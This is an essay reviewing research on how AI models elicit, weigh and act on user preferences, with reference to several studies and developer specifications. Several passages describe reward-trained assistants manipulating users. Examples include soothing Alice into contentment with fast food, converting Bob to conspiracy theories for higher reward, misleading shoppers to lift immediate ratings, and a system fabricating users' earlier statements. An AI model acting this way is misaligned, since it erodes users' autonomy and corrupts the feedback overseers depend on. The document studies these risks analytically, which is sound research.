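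Requests that bind the user's later self are the hardest case, because the user has declared both of the conflicting preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

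Alice's authority over her own life doesn't settle whether to follow her earlier request or her later one. Sugden's criterion favours the later one, since refusing it takes away an opportunity. Mill lends this some support, because he thought people couldn't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery. But refusing Alice a burger restricts her far less than slavery would, and always following the latest request would make it impossible to ask for help with self-control. People who give a friend their car keys at a party are using their freedom, and would have reason to be annoyed if the friend handed them back when asked at midnight.

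It seems to matter whether Alice foresaw the craving. Her first request was about this kind of evening, so the assistant learns nothing from her wanting a burger now that she hadn't already taken into account. A new diagnosis would be different, and so would a calm decision on a Sunday morning that the arrangement was a mistake. The assistant could reasonably resist the craving but not the calm decision. In practice it may be unable to tell them apart, and if it can't, a short delay does less harm than a permanent refusal. Alice can also order the food herself, which makes the refusal much easier to defend than if the assistant controlled her money.

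### When the assistant changes the judge

So far, Alice has changed her own mind. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that a company trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than reminding her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and she relaxes and ends up truly content with her fast food. She approves of the assistant and of how it influenced her, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

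Unlike the applicant's friend, an assistant trained on approval has something like a stake in making users like warm comments, because it can score well either by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes their wants. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests this risk is real, since a month with a warm model made participants more likely to say they would seek AI companionship.

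To make the problem precise, Carroll and colleagues let the user's standard of judgement change over time. The total score for an assistant is then:

total score = Σ R_θ(what happens at each step)

R is the reward, and θ is the state of mind in which someone judges the step, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The formula in ordinary training methods omits θ, which leaves the choice of θ implicit.

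In one of the paper's examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and each step is scored by how Bob feels at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does best by converting him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, a single step is enough to make converting him the better option.

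Using his original opinion would protect this Bob, but not someone who had believed in conspiracies from the start, because the AI would try to preserve that belief. Relying on original preferences can also push people into lives they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is.

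Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. The main choices are:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at the start | Keeps the user's early views in force after a legitimate change of mind |
| The user at each moment | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| The user at the end | Rewards any influence that leaves the user approving |
| An ideal version of the user | Someone has to choose the ideal |
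| Every version the user might become | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

Of the remaining three, one uses how the user would have developed without the AI as its standard, one forbids any influence on that development, and one ignores the future. The fourth row is the philosophers' fully informed self in mathematical form, and it has the same difficulty. The last row allows influence only if no possible version of the user would rather the AI had done nothing. Under this rule, the AI can't act in Bob's case because his two selves disagree.

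The mathematics also can't show which changes are bad. If the example used opera instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob found it tedious until someone taught him to enjoy it, all the numbers could stay the same, yet most people would think he had gained something. Asking whether Bob would still accept the change after learning how it came about would catch some manipulation, but a thorough enough influence would make him approve of the method too, as it did with Alice.

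*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes the standard of a good assistant as the target instead. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, offers information for hard choices but leaves the decision to the person, and allows the person's values to grow without manipulating the person. This standard fits the applicant's case well and explains why flattering someone into liking flattery is wrong even if it works. But it doesn't define the boundary between growth and manipulation, and the paper leaves the details of the standard for society to decide.

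A user's considered approval is good evidence when the assistant had little to do with forming it. The more the assistant has shaped the user's views, the less weight that approval deserves and the more the developer needs some other check, such as what the user declared before they started using it.

### Measuring a considered judgement

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way of collecting better-informed judgements. Companies usually ask for a rating as soon as a conversation ends, when users have to guess how the advice will turn out, so an AI can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a model first simulates what the person would do next and what would happen, and the rating comes afterwards.

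An imperfect simulation can still reduce the AI's incentive to mislead, as long as nothing the AI tells the user can alter the simulated result. For example, an AI's claim that a television has 8K resolution may impress the user, but it won't change the simulated television's picture quality.

The researchers trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, using ratings from a larger model that played the shopper. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given in hindsight. Each participant got a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and again in hindsight, after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. The researchers scored each decision 0 if the participant bought nothing and −1 if the product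 was unsuitable. Otherwise, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
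| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely indicated which chatbot was better. A company that relied only on those ratings might have picked the one that led most of its buyers to regret their purchase.

The result is convincing for people who, like Lonnie with the milk, lack a fact. The researchers assigned participants their preferences, so hindsight only told them whether the product satisfied those preferences. Hindsight wouldn't help with Alice, whose assistant changed what she wanted, because a contented Alice would also rate the simulated fast food highly. Liang and colleagues also note that a simple simulation may not capture situations that unfold over many stages. A job search is one such situation, and a simulator that wrongly predicted that employers would love gushing letters would teach the assistant to write them, even if the assistant had no incentive to mislead.

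In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to help people work out what they value before judging. In their first study, 21 students watched a simulated agent collect apples in a small grid divided into orchards, some belonging to other agents. Each student had to teach the software what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

The student commented on a few varied examples. A language model guessed which features the student was using, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others they might have overlooked. The student replied, revised their definition if they wanted to, and explained their view of another example the model was uncertain about. The student then labelled 50 examples, and the researchers checked how well the model predicted 20 of the labels.

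The model's accuracy was 68% with the reflective dialogue, compared with 59% for a similar system without it. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided which people or animals a driverless car should spare, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Both studies used versions of GPT-3.5, so current models would probably do better.

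Reflection was more useful when people disagreed. A pooled model did no better than chance at predicting what each student meant by respect. On the driverless cars, a simple pooled model reached 77%, though it had 30 examples from each person and the dialogue system had six. A pooled model was also hard to beat on chatbot ratings, because most people wanted much the same things.

The dialogue's effect on the students' views is less clear. Several said the model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant, which Blair and colleagues count as a benefit of reflection. It might also be a small case of an AI shaping the standard by which people later judge it. If a model suggests that respectful agents pick up rubbish, and the student then labels examples accordingly, the prediction will be more accurate whether the student recognized a value they already held or adopted the model's.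 All the labels came after the dialogue, so the study can't show which happened.

Researchers could tell these two effects apart by giving different lists of suggestions to students who start with the same view. If the students ended up with whatever definition their list favoured, the dialogue would be supplying the values. If they mostly rejected suggestions that didn't fit and reached similar definitions anyway, it would be helping them say what they already cared about. Asking them to label the examples again a month later, without the model, would show whether they still agreed with what they had decided.

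## How should a steerable model ask for preferences and act on them?

Blair and colleagues used a whole dialogue to find out what a student meant by one word. A commercial assistant usually gets a few seconds on a settings page, so its developer has to decide which short questions to ask and how much to trust the answers.

### Sliders, samples and sentences

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) compared four versions of a chatbot that differed in how users expressed their preferences. Three versions turned the user's input into the strength of a steering vector, while the fourth accepted only typed requests. The 14 participants first rated themselves from 1 to 10 on preferences such as budget versus luxury, then used each version for one everyday task, such as buying a gift or choosing a restaurant.

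To score the answers, the researchers measured whether the text was closer to Yelp reviews of, say, cheap or expensive businesses. They then checked how well these scores matched people's self-ratings:

| How the user steers | Correlation with self-rating | Participants' favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Picks between pairs of sample answers before the chat | 0.59 | 3 |
| Moves a slider during the chat | 0.46 | 6 |
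| Chats while the software learns from their reactions | 0.26 | 5 |
| Types requests only | 0.11 | 0 |

The last two correlations were not significantly different from zero. The version with sample answers did best, but perhaps not because of the samples. The steering strength set by people's picks in that version had almost no correlation with what the chatbot then said (0.04). One participant's picks produced a strong "budget" setting, and they had to keep asking for things like designer gifts to get what they wanted. Some of the good match must therefore come from what people typed after making their picks.

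The self-rating is also a declared preference, given on a scale much like a slider. The study can show which interface best reproduces an earlier self-rating, but not which one leads to answers that people would choose or approve of later. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the four versions, though with 14 people the study could have detected only a large difference.

The interviews are more informative. One participant complained that a slider's numbers depend on how the chatbot interprets a quality, and liked samples because they avoid "just picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". Another compared picking samples to an eye test. Samples have an advantage for qualities like warmth, which are easier to recognize than to define. For length or emojis, a plain request works as well and takes less effort. In the PRISM data, comments about length predicted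 ratings when sliders for general qualities didn't.

### Letting the model ask

People can also get concrete rules wrong. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked 388 people to explain their preferences about one of three things: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. Some wrote a short paragraph. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked them open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up test cases for them to judge. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases.

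The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six out of ten comparisons, and in seven when the researchers also counted speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three domains, though not significantly in the one about stolen bread. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

For email addresses, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. This may be noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about a ".edu" address would have revealed the gap in the rule.

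Blair and colleagues' study did not settle whether a model that helps people state their values also supplies those values. Li and colleagues found that people who had talked to GPT-4 gave about the same mix of answers to the test cases as people who had written paragraphs. That is mildly reassuring, but the overall mix wouldn't reveal changes that cancelled out across people.

Later work found that models often ask too few questions and then make unnecessary changes. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 models on ten tasks and allowed each up to five questions, but they asked an average of 1.48. In 29% of model-task combinations, the personalized answers fitted the user worse than generic ones because the models changed things that were already fine. Models that asked more questions tended to do better.

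But the questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for decisions such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two-thirds of the assistant's recommendations broke a requirement the user had been given. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

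People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable, since the answers they received fit their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. Being asked about installation seems to have made people assume that the installation was right.

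A developer who judges clarifying questions by user satisfaction will therefore overrate them. The assistant could reduce the problem by listing the user's fixed requirements beside its answer and showing how the answer meets each one. It could also ask questions only when the reply would change its answer. Before commenting on the whole cover letter, for instance, it might show the applicant a kind comment and a blunt one on the same sentence and ask which style they prefer for the rest.

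### A statement as evidence

Once the user has replied, the developer knows two things: what this person said, and what people in general turn out to like. A simple way to combine them is to take an average that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Precision here means one divided by the variance:

estimate = (m/σ² + s/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

In this formula, m is the pooled average, σ is how much people really differ, s is the value the user's statement implies, and τ is the typical error of such statements.

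In the PRISM data, the weight people gave to length averaged 0.23, with a spread of 0.17 between users. A weight of zero would mean that length makes no difference, and a negative weight that the person likes shorter answers. Suppose the applicant's request for brevity implies a weight of −0.10. The estimate then depends on how reliable such requests are:

| Typical error of the request (τ) | Share of the average given to the request | Estimated weight on length |
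|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 0.17 | 50% | 0.07 |
| 0.085 | 80% | −0.03 |

The value of −0.10 and the three errors are illustrative. In the first row, the developer would still expect the applicant to like longer answers, but less than most people do. In the last row, the developer would expect the applicant to slightly prefer shorter ones.

The error τ should depend on how the user came to make the statement. It should be large for a click on an unfamiliar label and smaller for a complaint about an answer the user has just read. For a vegetarian who asks for recipes without meat, τ is close to zero and the pooled average has almost no effect. A preselected option that the user never touched is not a statement and should be left out. A developer could estimate τ by following people who made the same request and measuring how much their later judgements vary around it.

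One easy mistake with this formula is to count a repeated statement as new evidence. If the applicant confirms "concise" a month later, they may be repeating an arbitrary first answer, so the second statement carries much of the same error as the first. Another is to fit m and τ to the wrong judgements, such as thumbs-up ratings. The estimate will then predict what the user enjoys at the time, including flattery.

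In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to many preferences at once. Their software learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. The software starts with the population's preferences, asks up to five questions, and after each reply updates its estimates of all the user's preferences, including those it never asked about. Its answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning.

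However, the users were simulated, and each had a fixed profile before the first question. The study shows that software can find settled preferences efficiently, but real users may not have them. In a variant with chattier simulated users, the reinforcement learning system made up earlier statements by the users, who responded as if they had said them.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tested a system of this kind on people. They trained an assistant on simulated users, then adapted it to each of 34 participants by steering its activations in response to simple feedback. Participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions, though growing familiarity could explain part of the increase.

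### When an instruction is just an instruction

A model should use averaging only to fill in what the user has left open. Suppose the applicant asks for 50 words because the answer has to fit a box on a form, and the pooled data favours 150. Giving each figure equal weight would produce a 100-word answer, which wouldn't fit. The applicant is stating a requirement of the task, not a taste that the developer could estimate better, and the developer doesn't know about the box.

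The assistant should follow explicit instructions for the current task outright, within its safety rules. Respecting users' authority over their own affairs requires this, and the risk is small because someone who finds a 50-word answer too short can ask for more.

A standing setting such as "Keep answers short" is a clear instruction for everyday questions, and the assistant should follow it for those. It is weaker evidence of what the user wants on a task they weren't thinking of when they wrote it, such as commenting on a two-page cover letter. In that case, the assistant could give the three most important comments and offer the rest.

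Whether a steered model follows a direct request also depends on how it is built. Bo and colleagues tested whether a written request could change the answers of five small models while a steering vector was also acting on them. For preferences about cost, the request had a significant effect on only one model. With the other four, a user who had set the slider to "budget" might ask for somewhere special and still get a chain restaurant. Developers who use steering vectors need to test that a new request can override an earlier slider setting.

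### Settings that allow for mistakes

Even a good estimate will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how easily users can discover and correct a bad setting.

A trial period would help when first impressions don't last. The applicant could choose warm answers for three weeks, and the app would then ask whether to keep them. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, the appeal of warm models faded, which supports a later check, but no participant had chosen which model to try. The check also interrupts the user, and by then a warm assistant may have changed what they want. It would be more informative to show the user two unlabelled answers, one warm and one plain, to something they asked that week, and remind them what they originally chose and why.

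Making settings easy to reverse limits the damage from any wrong one, including one the software inferred. The participant whose sample picks led to the wrong budget corrected it by typing, and others in the same study wanted to be able to edit what the chatbot had learned about them. This evidence is encouraging but comes from only 14 people in a one-hour session. Defaults have a large effect on organ donation choices even when one click can change them, which suggests that easy reversal won't help users who never think of it. Easy reversal also makes a setting less useful to people who wanted it to protect them from a passing mood.

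Separate settings for each task address a different problem, that a preference can be right for one task and wrong for another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* points out that someone can want directness in one context and caution in another. One of Bo and colleagues' participants wanted to keep work and personal profiles apart. This and the differences in PRISM between one person's conversations suggest that preferences depend on the task, but they don't show that users would be better off managing a setting for each one.

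Asking about preferences separately for each task means asking more questions. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this trade-off. Users gain when the output fits them but lose a little with every question they answer, and the AI has to guess whatever it doesn't ask. Three settings for each of ten tasks would mean 30 choices, which few people would bother to make. The AI would need fewer questions if it started every task from the user's general settings and applied a correction made while writing a cover letter only to cover letters.

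Limits on the strength of a trait have the best experimental support. Bo and colleagues found that each model had a range within which stronger steering expressed the preference more clearly, and that text quality fell outside it. They matched the ends of their slider to the ends of that range, so users lose nothing of value. A limit based on taste is harder to justify. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked moderate warmth best on average, but a cap at that level would stop the minority who want more from getting it, so a warning would be fairer.

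Settings that bind the user's later self would help people like Alice stick to a decision about fast food, but they could also trap someone whose circumstances have changed. Alice's case is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often people would later be glad of the restriction. A cautious version would let the user choose what the setting covers, when it expires and how long they must wait to cancel it. Binding settings that restrict only the assistant are much less troubling. Xuan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells it always to ask before spending more than $50.

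### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had earlier classed most of the document as overridable defaults. A user can therefore adjust a great deal, but only within boundaries that OpenAI sets.

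OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version keeps the order of authority, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

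The most relevant addition to OpenAI's Model Spec is a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This is close to treating a declared preference as evidence, since a saved preference becomes one clue among several. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". They don't yet do this reliably. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, reports that by OpenAI's own account its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec.

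The Spec addresses long-term interests mainly through two of its five values, human agency and care. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. An assistant that follows the value of human agency would tell the applicant what purely encouraging comments leave out, then let them decide.

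Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* describes heuristics for weighing helpfulness to Anthropic, to businesses that build on Claude and to users, and for weighing helpfulness against other values. Under *Claude's Constitution*, users can adjust some defaults, for example by asking for harsh feedback or crude language. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. Honesty is much less adjustable, because the constitution rules out even white lies. Claude can therefore use a gentle tone with the applicant, but shouldn't praise an opening paragraph it judges to be weak.

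The constitution also warns against serving people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and it accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. This test is harder for a model to apply than OpenAI's emphasis on agency, because the model has to predict what the user would endorse, and the user may never have thought about it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

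### The charge of paternalism

A critic could say that this gives a company permission to ignore its customers. In the first row of the table on length, the applicant asks for short answers and the developer concludes that they probably like long ones, mainly because other people do. It is strange to let other people's tastes override what someone says about their own. The company making the estimate may also profit when people talk to its assistant for longer, and the user can't see the calculation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises a similar worry about models that choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of what is good.

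Developers can't avoid interpreting what users say. "Concise" doesn't specify a number of words, so somebody has to decide what it means for a cover letter. OpenAI interpreted "nerdy" without checking what users meant by it, and its model started bringing up goblins. Developers can take a request seriously by using evidence about what people who made the same request turned out to want.

The objection is also weaker if the estimate is used only where the user hasn't stated a preference. The applicant can say "no, under 100 words", and that overrides the estimate. Such a specific correction also has a small error, so it should count for far more than the pooled average next time. When later behaviour seems to conflict with a setting, the developer can ask the user again instead of secretly changing the setting.

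This reply works best for things users can see. The applicant will notice and can object if the assistant gives longer answers than they asked for, but they may never find out that it is being less candid than they asked. A developer who departs from a user's setting for candour, agreement or emotional tone should therefore tell the user, because users can't overrule an estimate they don't know about.
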